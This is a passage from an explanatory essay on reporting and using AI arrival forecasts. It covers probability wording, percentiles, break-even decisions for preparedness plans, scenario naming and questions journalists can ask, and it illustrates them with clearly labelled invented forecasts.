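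The word "unlikely" can also encourage readers to dismiss a risk. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, people took both "unlikely" and "a small probability" to mean between 15% and 20%. But 53% thought that a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 26% for "a small probability". "Unlikely" also made people think of reasons why the event wouldn't happen. In a later experiment, a numerical range, 10–33%, worked about as well as "a small probability". A forecaster whose 10th percentile is the end of 2027 should therefore write "a 10% chance by the end of 2027" rather than "unlikely before 2028".

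Using numbers can help or hurt a forecaster's reputation. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark) found that if an event happens after a forecaster gave it a low probability, people find the forecaster more credible if they used a number instead of a word. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found the same, but found the reverse when the low-probability event didn't happen. An event correctly given a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten, so a forecaster who cared only about reputation might prefer words. The better reason to use numbers is that other people can score them.

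Collins and Mandel also found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than numbers do, but convey the probability less clearly. A forecaster who wants people to act can give the number, then say in a separate sentence what they think people should do.

People also get confused by the time period a forecast covers. Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether to evacuate an imaginary town after a volcanic forecast. Many misunderstood how the stated probability related to the period, and in one comparison more of them chose to evacuate in the less likely scenario. Other research on hazard forecasts found that people given a ten-year window think an event is less likely today than in the tenth year. A reader of "41% by the end of 2029" may likewise imagine the event happening in 2029. Adding the chance for an earlier date, such as 10% by the end of 2027, shows that the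 risk starts sooner.

### Which number a decision needs

People who watch volcanoes have to decide how high a probability should trigger an alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms against catastrophic loss* uses a model that estimates the probability of an eruption within 48 hours, and compares the false alarms, missed eruptions and total costs across a full range of alarm thresholds. The more a missed eruption costs relative to a false alarm, the lower the threshold should be.

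An official preparing for advanced AI can use the same reasoning. Suppose that at the end of 2026 the official trusts the invented forecast from the first table, whose median is the end of 2030. An emergency plan would cost $30 million and would prevent $200 million of damage if the AI arrived while the plan was still usable.

| Plan stays usable until | Chance of arrival by then | Expected damage prevented | Expected gain after cost |
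|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | $20 million | −$10 million |
| End of 2028 | 28% | $56 million | $26 million |
| End of 2030 | 50% | $100 million | $70 million |

The plan pays for itself if the chance of arrival exceeds 30/200, or 15%. The forecast reaches 15% around April 2028, so a plan that stays usable beyond then is worth buying. An official who used the median would turn down a plan that lasts until the end of 2028 and give up an expected $26 million. The relevant percentile depends on the costs. It would be the 10th if the plan prevented $300 million of damage, and the 20th if it prevented $150 million.

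A colleague who gives a 9% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 would value the two-year plan at $18 million and turn it down. If the plan prevented $400 million in damage, both would buy it, because even the colleague would value it at $36 million. Their disagreement affects the decision only when the break-even probability falls between their two forecasts.

For a project that takes five years to have any effect, the key number is the chance of arrival within five years. In the invented forecast this is 57%, so if the project is worthless after arrival, it keeps 43% of its value on average. A one-year project keeps 90%. The longer project must therefore be about 2.1 times as valuable to be the better choice. On Ord's curve, which gives a one in five chance of arrival within five years, 1.25 times as valuable would be enough.

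Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, allowing for AI timelines leaves it their best about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next best. This guess depends on Ord's later dates. Ord also notes that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favors quick projects even if a slower one would finish in time.

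The expected value of a long career depends on the whole forecast curve, and someone who plans only for the median ignores the years after it. Suppose someone plans to work from 2027 to 2050, and only the years before the milestone count. If arrival is spread evenly within each period in the table, they can expect about 7.5 useful years, even though the median is four years away. If they also have twice as much influence per year from 2037 on, those later years provide almost half of the career's expected value, even though the forecast gives a 77% chance that the milestone arrives before 2037.

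One commenter on the forum post *Enough about AI timelines* argued that people plan too much around a median year for AGI and should plan around a distribution. Another preferred policies that don't depend on exact dates. Such policies work for some decisions, but whether a research group should start a five-year project depends partly on when it expects AGI.

### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend in their RAND report that governments use forecasts to help choose which scenarios to plan for. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and would have severe consequences. Agencies should likewise plan for AI arriving soon, even if they think it probably won't.

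Some preparations are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Others make sense only for certain dates. Officials who impose strict near-term safety requirements are assuming early arrival, while those who wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming they will have time to respond. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state these assumptions openly and match each policy to the evidence that matters for it. Safety measures should take effect when an AI system demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if it is not yet on sale. Help for workers can start once jobs are actually lost, but governments have to set up the benefit and retraining systems years earlier.

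They also recommend deciding in advance what would prompt a review, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume late arrival.

However, they warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a fixed response, because it is hard to define the threshold or know the right response in advance. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and other impressive milestones, but no single one has dramatically changed policy. Their own advice has a similar weakness, since officials can ignore a review as easily as a milestone. A government could reduce that risk by naming the person who must conduct the review, setting a deadline and requiring a public explanation if nothing changes. The automation trigger also needs data that AI companies hold, so it won't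 work unless they share it.

Preparing too much also has drawbacks. Badly designed rules can favor large companies over small ones, discourage research and block defensive uses of AI. People easily overlook these losses because nobody can count the inventions that never happened. A low break-even probability justifies a $30 million plan only if the plan would prevent the damage, and officials should question that assumption as closely as the forecast.

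Sarma and colleagues go too far when they call the choice between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". The choice matters a great deal to someone who needs two years to build an emergency team, though it may matter little for deciding whether to hire experts.

### Rewriting "AGI by 2028"

The claim "AGI by 2028" doesn't define AGI, give a probability or make clear whether "by 2028" means by the start or the end of the year. In the invented forecast, the chance is 10% by the start of 2028 and 28% by its end. A complete version of the forecast could look like this, with more invented details:

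| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, in the judgment of a named panel. A system that a company keeps to itself counts |
| Date made | December 31, 2026 |
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | End of 2027, end of 2030, about 2060 |
| Fixed-date probabilities | 28% by the end of 2028, 57% by the end of 2031 |
| Chance of never | 5% |
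| Condition | None. The forecast includes a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown. The chance by the end of 2028 is 33% without one and 8% with one |
| Previous forecast, December 31, 2025 | Same milestone and condition. Percentiles: spring 2028, mid-2032, about 2065. Probabilities: 16% by the end of 2028, 46% by the end of 2031 |
| Reasons the median changed | A year without arrival: 2 months later. Faster measured progress: 14 months earlier. Correction of a model error: 6 months earlier. Total: 18 months earlier |

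The first of the two fixed dates is close, so people can grade that forecast soon. The second is near the median, where forecasters with different views are likely to disagree most. Splitting the change into its causes takes some judgment, but even rough numbers let readers see that a third of the total shift came from fixing a mistake.

A news story could replace the whole table with one sentence, such as "The forecaster gives AI a 28% chance of matching top experts at almost all mental work by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance of taking until after about 2060 or never getting there." A headline could be "28% chance of expert-level AI by end of 2028".

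### Naming a scenario after its year

Setting a detailed story in its most likely year is reasonable, but one reader of Ord's essay found it slightly disingenuous that *AI 2027* used a year earlier than its authors' medians. The reader worried that after 2027 the public would dismiss the authors as people who are always wrong. One of the authors replied that the choice is fine if the year falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it. In the invented forecast, that range runs from 2028 to the mid-2040s and excludes very little, so being open about the choice matters more than staying within the range.

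The percentage should therefore appear with the title. A scenario set in the modal year of the invented forecast could be called "AI 2028: A Scenario", with the subtitle "Our most likely year, with a 28% chance of arrival by its end". Anyone who shares the title should share the subtitle too. The writers could instead put dates only in the text, though that would probably attract less attention.

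Another reader defended early scenarios because people should hear about a serious danger even if it is less than 50% likely to come that soon. That is a good reason to publish one, and also to print the percentage with it. A 28% chance of something this important is alarming enough without readers mistaking the scenario for a prediction.

### Questions for readers and journalists

- **What exactly has to happen, and who will decide whether it has?** Without an answer, forecasts of different events can look like a disagreement about dates.
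- **Is the year a mode, a median or something else, and what is the chance of arrival by its end?** This keeps people from reading "most likely year" as "more likely than not".
- **What are the 10th and 90th percentiles, and what is the chance of never?** These guard against ignoring an early risk, and against calling the forecast refuted after one quiet year.
- **Does the forecast assume that nobody slows AI down?** If so, its probabilities may be too high for someone who expects a slowdown.
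- **Is this the forecaster's final view or the output of a model?** A single run of a model can give a date that its own builders don't believe.
- **Did the forecaster start from a date or a probability?** Without this, a difference in wording can look like a difference of opinion.
- **What did the same person say last time, about the same milestone and using the same statistic?** Without this, a change of statistic can look like a change of mind, as it did in the press coverage of *AI 2027*.
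- **Which number does my decision depend on?** A median can't tell someone whether to prepare for next year or start a five-year project.
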